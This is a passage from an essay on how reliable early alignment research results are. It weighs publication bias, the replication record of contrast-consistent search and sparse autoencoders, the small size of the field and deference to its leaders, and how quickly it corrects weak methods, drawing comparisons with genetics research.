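Competition for credit could affect what researchers publish as well as what they work on. Ioannidis (2005) argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that findings are less likely to be true in a "hot" field, where many teams work on the same questions. If that applies to alignment, the early papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deserved less trust because so many people were writing them.

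### Ten teams and one lucky result

Suppose a field tests 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. A study detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time and wrongly supports a false one 5% of the time. If one team tests each hypothesis, the field gets 16 correct positive findings and 4 false ones, so 80% of its positive findings are right.

Now suppose ten teams test each hypothesis, and readers accept it if any team reports a positive result. Nearly all 20 true hypotheses pass, but so do about 32 of the 80 false ones, because each has ten chances to get lucky. Only 38% of the accepted hypotheses are true. In general the proportion is

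$$\frac{R(1-\beta^n)}{R(1-\beta^n)+1-(1-\alpha)^n},$$

where $n$ is the number of teams, $R$ is the ratio of true to false hypotheses, $\alpha$ is the chance of supporting a false one and $\beta$ is the chance of missing a true one.

The extra teams do harm only because readers don't see the negative results. If all ten teams published, readers could require three positive results out of ten, and about 96% of the hypotheses that passed would be true. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this point in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, a reply to Ioannidis. They also cited a survey of reported links between genes and diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

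Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's argument that most published findings are false was partly circular, because in his model no study can provide more than modest evidence. This objection weakens the claim about most findings more than the claim that findings from crowded fields are less reliable, which requires only some false positives and some unpublished negative results.

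Negative results become easier to publish once a claim is famous enough to be worth refuting. In 2005 Ioannidis and Trikalinos called the resulting swings from extreme claims to extreme refutations the "Proteus phenomenon". *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* illustrates it with a genetic link whose size the first study overestimated and the second underestimated.

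Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011), in *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon*, estimated publication bias from 1,167 results on 102 genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease. Among the first studies of a marker, results that weren't statistically significant were 44% as likely to be published as significant ones. In later studies, they were 84% as likely. In the two years after the first study, a non-significant result that pointed the same way as that study was about 73% as likely to be published as one that pointed the other way, with a margin of error from 55% to 96%. So readers may need to discount early refutations as well as early positive findings.

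### Popular proteins

In *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009) used research on yeast proteins to test whether popularity itself goes with unreliable results. They used software to collect more than 60,000 published statements that one protein interacts with another, then checked these against large automated experiments that test nearly all pairs of proteins at once. Those experiments produce many errors, but the errors don't depend on how fashionable a protein is.

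The experiments confirmed 17% of the statements, compared with less than 1% for random pairs of proteins. Statements about popular proteins were confirmed slightly less often. The odds of confirmation fell by about 5% when the two proteins' numbers of mentions, multiplied together, rose tenfold. In a smaller collection that experts had compiled by hand, the odds fell by about 17%.

The effect was much larger when Pfeiffer and Hoffmann counted each interaction once, however often it appeared in the literature. The odds then fell by about 37% for every tenfold rise in popularity. This is what Ioannidis's formula predicts, since researchers studying a popular protein have more chances to publish a false interaction at least once.

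Some of the unconfirmed interactions may be real but minor. Researchers who study a protein for decades will find partners it interacts with only under unusual conditions, which the automated experiments would miss. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* found a correlation of 0.52 between how often researchers had tested a protein and how many partners they had reported for it. This confirms that attention produces more findings, but it doesn't show how many of the extra partners are mistakes.

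### Luck or a weak comparison

Alignment researchers could be misled in the way Ioannidis describes, when many teams test the same method and report their results selectively. If so, the first result should shrink or vanish when somebody repeats the same test, and publishing every attempt would solve the problem.

A weak comparison could also make early results misleading. A new method may look good because its inventors tested it against a poor baseline or none. If so, repeating the test should give the same numbers, but the advantage should disappear when somebody adds a better baseline. Replication alone won't reveal the problem, because every team that leaves out that baseline will reach the same wrong conclusion.

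### CCS and the direction of greatest variation

Farquhar and colleagues replicated the original result for contrast-consistent search (CCS), getting accuracies on ordinary prompts in line with those Burns and colleagues had reported. They also applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, to the difference between a model's activity for "Yes" and for "No". PCA doesn't use the idea that a statement and its negation can't both be true, which was the rationale for CCS. Yet the two methods gave the same answers more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would have.

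Burns and colleagues had introduced this PCA baseline in their own paper, where it was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Scott Emmons pointed this out in May 2023. The contrasting pairs of prompts apparently accounted for most of CCS's performance, and the formula added little.

The formula also rewarded the wrong thing. Besides the proof about arbitrary properties such as "Banana" and "Shed", Farquhar and colleagues proved that anyone can take a CCS probe and turn it into one that sorts the questions in any way they like, with exactly the same score. (They proved this for a slightly corrected version of the formula.)

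In one of their less artificial experiments, the prompt described a character called Alice who classifies texts correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. PCA mostly gave the right answer, so the simpler method was more robust here. In another experiment, on questions that invite common misconceptions, instructing the model to take each question literally raised the accuracy of the unsupervised methods, although a method that detected the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording.

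### SAEs as classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. The researchers expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as having few examples or some wrong labels. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they compared a toolkit of five ordinary methods with the same toolkit plus SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method from each toolkit that did best on validation data and used it in the final test.

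With plenty of balanced data, the larger toolkit selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and performed slightly worse on average than the smaller one. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. Validation data would mislead when labels were wrong or test data was unfamiliar, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one. The SAE probe did worse on average. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

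This study also contains the nearest thing in the record to a failed replication. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. In the new study, SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets. These probes used the model's activity at the last word of each text, whereas Anthropic had combined activity from all the words. When the SAE probes also combined all the words, their win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe was given a better way to combine words, by learning which ones to weight most. The new study's researchers didn't have Anthropic's dataset, so they couldn't tell whether it was one of the few that favour SAEs or whether the original baseline had been too weak.

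SAEs did have one success, in exposing labelling errors in a well-known grammar dataset. A feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. An ordinary probe could also find the errors, but on the mislabelled sentences, the SAE feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often than the probe did.

### Steering a model towards a topic

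In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs could detect a concept in a text and make a model write about it. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

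| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in average activity | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A very simple method, the difference in average activity, beat SAEs at both tasks. A researcher subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

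The last two rows show that the descriptions caused much of the trouble with detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic descriptions often miss abstract concepts. The same SAEs did far better when labelled examples, instead of a written description, determined which feature to use. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so even the SAEs' better score is unimpressive. Choosing features by how well they detected a concept also didn't improve steering.

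In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that AxBench had been unfair to SAEs. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched SAE features to the tags. They filtered the matches for features likely to affect the model's output, kept the best 50 and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

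Jørgensen and Hansen also retested 100 random features with their old descriptions and got much the same poor result as Wu and colleagues. So the AxBench finding replicated, and the improvement came from choosing and labelling the features differently. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested whether the SAE could steer towards each of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected promising features first. Their result is useful to someone who wants to know what a particular feature does, but less so to someone who needs to control a particular behaviour, since the SAE may have no good feature for it. Their comparison with LoRA is also loose, because they took its score from AxBench instead of testing it on the new topics. Prompting did better on those topics than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

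Enthusiasm after "Golden Gate Claude" was followed by a harsh refutation and then by a result in between, which looks like the Proteus phenomenon. But the studies addressed somewhat different questions, which could explain the pattern without selective reporting.

### Good scores for random numbers

Researchers often judge an SAE by asking a language model to describe the SAE's features, then scoring how well the descriptions predict when the features are active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this score on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the models' learned weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activity and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the larger models, the scores were often close to those for the trained models. Scores fell to about chance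 only in a control test, where the researchers kept the trained model but scrambled its input so that the same word looked different each time it appeared.

The gap between the scores of trained and random networks was clearer in the smaller models. This agrees with the original SAE work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that the score separated the two in a one-layer model. Their check was sound for that model, but it didn't carry over to the larger models that people studied later.

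Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The score did not reflect this difference because a description like "active on the word *cat*" is easy to verify.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active once in 16 examples and others once in 300,000. The paper reported a 9% recovery rate in February 2026, but a revised version showed that the rate depends on the type of SAE. Three of four designs recovered 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so measuring reconstruction alone would not have revealed this difference.

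The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones, which is worrying if they are meant to catch rare but dangerous behaviour. When every feature in the artificial data was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and the other three designs recovered almost none.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE close to its random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72. But each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. SAEs whose directions couldn't move at all scored only 0.57–0.62 on fact-editing, though they matched the trained SAEs on one classification test. Korznikov and colleagues presented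 their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

### Which failure is commonest?

The studies contain three kinds of failure. In the first, somebody repeats a test and gets a different result. In the second, the result holds but a simpler method does as well. In the third, the score measures something other than what people cared about.

| Claim | Did the original result fail to replicate? | Did a simpler method do as well? | Did the score mislead? |
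|---|---|---|---|
| CCS finds what a model knows | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAE features make better classifiers | Possibly | Usually | No |
| SAE features are a good way to steer | Not retested | Yes | No |
| Features with clear descriptions reflect what a model learned | Not at the original scale | Not tested | Yes |
| Good reconstruction means the right features | No | Partly | Yes |

The most common failure is that a simpler method did just as well, and DeepMind's probing experiment adds another case. Misleading scores are nearly as common, and counting Chanin's audit of SAEBench would narrow the gap further. There are no clear failures to replicate. The record therefore fits the view that early papers made weak comparisons much better than it fits Ioannidis's account, in which many teams test an idea and some get positive results by luck.

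His account may still apply to the many small variations on SAEs, since in Chanin's audit the winner on some measures depended on the random starting point. If 20 teams each try a new design and only those that come out ahead publish, some of the published improvements will be due to luck. Checking this would require the results of the unpublished attempts.

### Did the boom cause the faults or expose them?

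All these failures could have happened to methods that nobody was excited about. Suppose there are 20 fashionable methods and 20 obscure ones, with serious flaws in ten of each. If researchers rigorously test 18 of the fashionable methods and two of the obscure ones, they would expect to find about nine flawed fashionable methods and one flawed obscure one. The fashionable methods would look far less reliable, even though both groups contain the same number of flawed methods.

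Pfeiffer and Hoffmann avoided this problem because their automated experiments tested popular and unpopular proteins alike. AxBench is the closest equivalent for alignment, since it tested several methods the same way. SAEs came third of the seven methods that steer a model by changing its internal activity. They beat linear probes, which scored 0.098, and a type of trained steering vector that scored 0.026, although neither had attracted a comparable boom. This is evidence that SAEs were not unusually bad. Showing whether earlier papers had exaggerated more about SAEs than about the other methods would require comparing each method's published claims with its result. The best of the seven was a new method that Wu and colleagues had invented themselves, so its score is also an early result that others have yet to test.

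Popularity can also improve the evidence. Ioannidis acknowledged that a hot field may attract larger studies and adopt better standards. Both AxBench and the study of 113 datasets used Gemma Scope, which DeepMind released when interest in SAEs was at its peak. Without it, independent researchers would have had to train their own large SAEs to show the method's flaws.

Ambition is another possible cause. In a later essay, *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, Ioannidis (2006) suggested that the greatest threat to credibility may be that researchers test ideas with little chance of being right. A method that promises to read a model's knowledge without labels, or to list all its concepts, attracts researchers because success would be remarkable, but it is also unlikely to succeed. Popularity and disappointment could therefore be correlated even if neither caused the other.

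Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are included here because they lost favour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was at least as fashionable, and its early advantage over the original GPT-3 led to years of commercial use. To estimate how much popularity harms reliability, researchers would have to select methods at publication, before anyone knows which will fail, and test the popular and neglected ones against the same baselines.

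## What changes when a field is small and its members read the same sources?

Several hundred people do technical alignment research, and perhaps one or two hundred of them work on interpretability. Many follow the same few laboratories and read the same forums. Small size and shared reading tend to go together, but they affect herding differently and can occur separately, as when a large field depends on one set of sources or a small one contains groups that rarely talk to each other.

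### Counting the field

By September 2025 about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations, up from roughly 300 people in 2022. These estimates come from searches for organisations and from staff information on their websites. They leave out academics who study safety outside a dedicated organisation, as well as several Chinese institutes. They may also be too low for some listed groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 researchers, but one of its members puts the number at about 18.

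Ten organisations, with about 122 staff, fall under interpretability. This figure is even rougher, because each organisation has only one category. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count towards interpretability, and none of Google DeepMind's 30 do, although it has one of the best-known interpretability teams.

Counts from 2026 differ mainly in what they include. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the figure from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, as roughly 373 people focused on making AI safe, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 estimate was only 15 technical researchers. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many in six months, so the two figures probably cover different jobs.

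In June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett's *PSA* listed the few groups and people they knew to be working directly on how to align a superintelligence. These were the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. One commenter on *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", counting interpretability and research on supervising current models.

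The oncogene bandwagon was much larger. In 1987, the US National Institutes of Health funded 648 oncogene projects, with an average of about $159,000 each. If each grant paid for two or three people, the projects supported about 1,300 to 1,950 researchers, at least ten times the 2025 figure for interpretability.

### Fifty people or a thousand

Suppose each researcher's opinion of a method equals the truth plus an error. The errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of $n$ such opinions is then only as reliable as the average of

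$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Researchers | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.3$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between any two people's judgments is $\rho = 0.3$, fifty people give as much information as 3.2 independent people, and a thousand give as much as 3.3. The equivalent number of independent people can never exceed $1/\rho$, whatever the size of the group. When members share sources, a small field therefore judges a method badly, and a large field does only slightly better.

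An outsider helps much more than another insider. Someone whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's adds one independent opinion to the group's 3.2, while another 950 insiders add only 0.14. The outsider adds that much only if the others give her enough weight. If they weight all 51 opinions equally, she adds 0.12.

The formula holds for a simple average in which every pair of people is equally correlated, but researchers cluster in teams. Fifty people in ten teams of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each team and 0.1 between teams, are worth 5.7 independent people, even though teammates nearly always make the same mistakes. Differences between laboratories can therefore offset a lot of conformity within them.

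The parameter $\rho$ refers to errors, not opinions. If everyone rejects contrast-consistent search after checking the same valid proof, their opinions agree perfectly without any error.

Nobody has measured $\rho$ for alignment researchers, so 0.3 is only an illustration. One could estimate it by asking researchers to predict the results of unpublished experiments and checking how often they err in the same direction. The correlation is probably well above zero, given how much they read in common. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as central platforms for discussing AI safety within certain communities.

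Their own review excluded the forums and covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found through a search in November 2023. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and many others dealt with keeping a learning system within safe limits as it explores. People who publish such work may offer more independent opinions about alignment methods, provided they don't learn about those methods from the same forums.

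### How much weight a leader should get

Deference to one prominent person is enough to produce a correlation of 0.3. Suppose that each researcher's opinion is 40% what a leading figure thinks and 60% what her own evidence suggests, and that all these sources are equally error-prone. Any two researchers' errors then correlate at

$$\rho=\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.6^2}\approx 0.31.$$

If members cut the weight they give the leader from 40% to 20%, the correlation between their views drops to 0.06. However many members there are, their combined views can then be worth at most those of 17 independent people, up from about 3.

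Any one researcher can reasonably give the leader's opinion 40% of the weight. If the leader's evidence is as good as her own, she would do best to weight the two equally. But this harms the field's combined opinion, because the fifty researchers' own mistakes largely cancel out while the leader's mistake remains, since they all share it. A weight of 40% would be best for the field as a whole only if the leader's evidence were as informative as that of 33 other researchers combined.

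### One laboratory, one mentor, one funder

Anthropic has probably influenced interpretability more than any other laboratory. Its paper was the second of the two founding papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but it was the one Neel Nanda chose to replicate. SAE research would have existed without Anthropic, though it might have grown more slowly. DeepMind also influenced the field through its free dictionaries and its March 2025 announcement.

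Elsewhere in alignment, one person's judgement can set an organisation's direction. Nguyen and Barnett describe the Alignment Research Center, which had about four researchers in 2025, as working on a research bet by its founder, Paul Christiano. The 2025 estimate covers 70 organisations, two of which had closed, and lists 16 of them under a single researcher's name. These groups may follow their leaders closely and still disagree with one another. The example of the ten teams suggests that this is much less harmful than everyone following the same leader.

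Mentors have more influence now that so many newcomers enter through fellowships. AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, over three times the number of full-time technical staff in 2025. Senior researchers who can supervise them are scarce. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) collected the projects on offer at four programmes and treated each as a bet by the mentor. A fellow may have no opinion about whether the bet is good, and may have joined the project because it was the place she could get, as some of Fujimura's students did.

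Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in the area. One of the foundation's grantmakers has said that when it isn't doing something, this is often because nobody has had time to think about it. In those cases, a researcher would be wrong to treat the lack of a grant as evidence against her method.

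Large fields can also have a dominant funder. The National Cancer Institute had a similar position in cancer research. Coefficient Giving has less control over interpretability research than its funding share suggests, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for their own teams.

### The complaint about "genius worship"

When Nanda explained why his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked him, adding that most people change course quietly. But the critic also urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", particularly around Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research. The critic argued that the approach had dominated for years and that its disappointing outcome was foreseeable. The critic already had doubts in 2021, when they deliberately left interpretability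 out of a list of open problems in machine-learning safety.

Many readers disagreed with the comment. One person accepted its point but thought it applied to society in general, and that admiring people can be a healthy source of motivation. As a remedy, they suggested deliberately looking for neglected ideas. Another person defended the attention to leading figures, arguing that a few people have far more impact than the rest, but agreed that the community overvalues curiosity-driven theory compared with trying simple baselines.

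The second reply is right that deference can be sensible, and Olah may well know much more about interpretability than a typical researcher. But the calculation above shows that deference is hard to justify, so a leader can get too much attention even if they deserve more than anyone else.

The critic's case is also incomplete, because showing that deference kept interpretability dominant would require evidence that people chose it because of Olah and not because of the results his team published. Interpretability was also losing share among safety papers at the main AI conferences over those years, so it was dominant at most within the community that reads the forums. People may also overestimate a famous person's influence by crediting them with a shift that their name merely became attached to, as another comment in the discussion pointed out.

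Leaders can also speed up a correction. In a July 2025 interview, Nanda said he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". If much of the field listens to one person, it hears about that person's doubts quickly, which is good only if the doubts are right.

### Can researchers share too much?

In the cascade models, people went wrong because they saw each other's choices and not the evidence behind them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a group can also go wrong when its members share all their evidence. His researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that could be better or worse. Each round has three steps:

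1. Every researcher uses the method that she currently thinks is better.
2. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network.
3. She updates her confidence in the new method by Bayes' rule and chooses again.

Researchers learn nothing about the new method by using the old one. If they all return to the old method after some unlucky results with the new one, nobody produces the evidence that would show their mistake.

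For example, three researchers might each be choosing between an old method that works half the time and a new one that works 60% of the time if it is good and 40% if it is bad. Each starts with odds of 2 to 1 that the new method is good. A success with it multiplies a researcher's odds by $0.6/0.4=1.5$, and a failure divides them by 1.5. After two more failures than successes, her odds are $2/1.5^2\approx 0.89$, so she gives up on the new method.

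If the new method is good, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes by two is $(0.4/0.6)^2$, or 44%. If the three researchers share every result before anyone tries again, they all have the same evidence and give up together, so the group has a 44% chance of abandoning a good method. If they work separately and compare results much later, each has a 44% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only 9%. Anyone who continued will by then have enough good results to persuade the others to return to the method.

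The disadvantage of working separately is that it takes longer. A researcher working alone collects a third as much data as the group does, and those who give up on the better method spend months on the worse one. Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled fastest, but groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results, were more likely to settle on the better method.

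*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), a later paper by Zollman, uses stomach ulcers as an example. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it only in the 1980s, and they were right. The paper also found that stubbornness can protect a group in the same way as limited communication, because researchers with strong initial opinions keep testing a method after others have given up on it. Combining the two did harm, because researchers then held on to bad methods for too long.

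Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that limited communication helps only when the group is small, each round produces little data, and the two methods are close in quality. Otherwise the fully connected group is about as accurate and reaches its conclusion sooner.

The example behaves as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor describe. If each of the three researchers runs 100 trials before anyone updates, they pool 300 results. The chance that failures then outnumber successes by at least two is less than one in a thousand, so keeping the researchers apart would gain almost nothing. The same is true if thirty researchers run ten trials each. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor also questioned whether such models can guide real scientific communities at all.

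Alignment is a small enough field to be closer to that narrow range than most sciences are, but whether the other two conditions hold depends on the question. DeepMind's comparison of SAE probes with linear probes used thousands of prompts and found a clear difference on unfamiliar ones, so more communication can only help in that case. Nobody has comparable data on whether a method will work on systems far more capable than today's, so a few discouraging results could end a line of research too early.

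Theoretical alignment may be such a case. One reply under *PSA* said it was in a slump because people struggle to see how it applies to language models. Another answered that the Alignment Research Center's theory is meant for language models, but is an ambitious project with a different balance of risk and reward from incremental work. If nearly everyone moves to experiments on current models, few people will still be working on theory to discover whether that was a mistake. A third reply saw value in scattered independent researchers because people who are too concentrated tend to pursue similar ideas, which is much the same reason they are valuable in Zollman's model.

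### What a small field escapes

New ideas have trouble getting noticed in large fields. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that as a field publishes more papers a year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. New papers also became less likely to join the most-cited ones. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work.

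Alignment is far below that size. A determined reader could keep up with one subfield, even with forum posts and preprints added to the 1,282 conference papers on safety in 2025. SAEs went from two founding papers to the most popular tools of their type in about sixteen months, which would probably have taken longer in a field with a fixed canon. But weak ideas get attention as quickly as strong ones in an open field, so openness protects against stagnation more than against fads. Alignment researchers who publish at the big machine-learning conferences also compete for attention in a very large field.

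Small size helps in two other ways. Researchers who know one another can ask why someone adopted or dropped a method, as Marks and Nanda did in public, so they don't have to infer the reasons from the choice alone. This removes one of the main conditions for an information cascade, though asking can't produce evidence that nobody has collected. A field of a few hundred researchers is also too small a market to support many suppliers with a stake in one method, like the stake Oncor had in oncogenes. The start-up Goodfire, with about 29 staff, is a partial exception.

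The clearest disadvantage of a small field is that a fashion leaves few people to work on anything else. Suppose 80% of a field follows the fashion and each alternative needs eight people to make progress, as in the earlier example based on Kitcher's model. Of 122 interpretability researchers, 24 would remain, enough for three alternatives. In a field of 1,900, 380 would remain, enough for 47.

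## What changes when experiments take days rather than years?

Researchers published a refutation of contrast-consistent search (CCS) about 12 months after the method appeared, and Google DeepMind's team stepped back from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after about 18 months. Psychiatry took roughly two decades to test its "depression genes" properly. The alignment corrections seem to have come sooner because alignment experiments are much quicker than psychiatric ones. But those experiments often take hours or days, so something else also delayed the corrections, which took a year or more.

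### Two decades of depression genes

In the 1990s researchers couldn't afford to scan whole genomes, so they picked a few genes that seemed likely to matter for depression. They favoured a variant of a gene that helps regulate serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Early studies of such "candidate genes" reported promising links, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results.

In 2019 Matthew Keller and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested 18 genes, each the subject of at least ten earlier studies, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a set, the genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. In CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Keller said he hoped this was "the final nail in the coffin".

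The earlier studies had been far too small. In the largest genome-wide study of depression at the time, the variant most strongly linked to the illness raised the odds of it by about 4%, and a study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. Among 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for interactions between genes and people's circumstances, the median sample was 345, yet 65% reported positive results. Selective publication helps explain this, since 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

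Supporters could also explain each failure away by suggesting that the gene mattered only in people under stress, as a famous paper proposed in the early 2000s, that another variant of the same gene was responsible, or that the diagnoses were unreliable. Keller's team had to address all these possibilities at once. It tested several measures of depression and of stress, and used simulations to show that even if half the diagnoses had been assigned at random, it would almost certainly have found effects large enough for earlier studies to detect.

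### How far the dates can move

The main period in the table for each method runs from the work that launched it to a prominent public challenge to its central claim. The last two columns give the shortest and longest defensible periods.

| Case | Main dates | Length | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CCS | December 2022 to December 2023 | 12 months | under 1 month | 25 months |
| SAEs | September 2023 to March 2025 | 18 months | 8 months | over 3 years, not finished |
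| RLHF | June 2017 to July 2023 | 6 years | 8 months | over 9 years, not finished |
| Depression genes | 1996 to 2019 | 23 years | about 4 years | 28 years |

The CCS cycle could have ended within weeks, when the first detailed doubts appeared, or lasted until at least January 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues still described CCS as one of the available approaches. The SAE cycle could plausibly have ended as early as May 2024, when Stephen Casper criticized SAEs, but Anthropic was using them on a large scale in 2026. The gene cycle starts in 1996, when researchers described the serotonin variant, although studies of candidate genes go back to at least 1991. Replications were inconsistent by about 2000.

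Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits this scheme badly. Its interval ends with the July 2023 review of its flaws, but that review didn't lead developers to abandon it. Counting from ChatGPT's launch instead of the backflip paper also shortens the interval from six years to eight months.

CCS and SAEs were challenged much sooner than the genes were, as long as the same measure is used for each. First doubts took weeks or months for the two alignment methods and about four years for the genes. More decisive challenges took 12 to 18 months for the methods and 23 years for the genes. The six-month difference between CCS and SAEs is too small to mean much.

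The comparison still exaggerates how fast alignment corrects itself, because the field is young. Suppose researchers correct half of all weak methods after one year and the other half after twenty. In a ten-year-old field, every correction on record will have taken one year, and the other weak methods will still seem sound. Candidate-gene research was also notoriously slow to correct itself. A fair comparison would need many methods from each field. The one-month half-life that Du and colleagues reported for AI topics is not a substitute, since chance alone could produce that figure.

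### What made correction cheap, and what took a year

Critics of CCS could rely mostly on what its inventors had already provided. *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* (Huben, 2022) worked from the original paper and appeared within weeks of it. Burns and colleagues had put misleading text before questions to test whether CCS stayed accurate, but the text significantly hurt the performance of only one of the six models. Huben pointed out that the test might therefore reveal little about how robust CCS was.

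In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (March 2023), Roger called the research promising but thought people had "got a bit carried away". He built several different probes that were accurate and scored well on the CCS formula, so the formula didn't single out one direction as the truth. Two of the inventors answered his questions about their work. Scott Emmons's criticism in May used only numbers from the original paper.

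Open materials made the final refutation easier too. Farquhar and colleagues used three of the original datasets and one of the original models, the freely available T5-11B, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They also ran tests on Chinchilla, a larger DeepMind model that outsiders couldn't download. Like the earlier critics, they released their work without waiting for a journal.

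Researchers could then move on without new equipment. In the same month, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) pursued the goal of CCS with simpler probes. Mallen and Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt, and showed that probes could still recover the correct answer from the models' internal activity, even on harder problems than the probes were trained on. Someone who had worked on CCS already had most of the skills for this, whereas the radiation specialist in Fujimura's study had to send a student to another laboratory to learn new techniques.

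This explains why a correction could happen within a year, but not why it took that long. Huben had suggested in December 2022 that a model able to play roles might contain many truth-like features. The experiments with "Alice" demonstrated much the same problem a year later, and the "Banana" proof needed no data. Similarly, linear probes existed long before SAEs, so researchers could have compared the two on practical tasks from the start.

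The delay came mostly from waiting for someone to run a demanding test and publish the result. If an experiment takes two weeks of a 52-week cycle, running it twice as fast saves one week. Farquhar and his co-authors had a reason to examine CCS closely because they had been keen to use it themselves. A field might therefore shorten its cycles more by paying people to test popular methods than by making the tests faster.

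### Do leaders have to die first?

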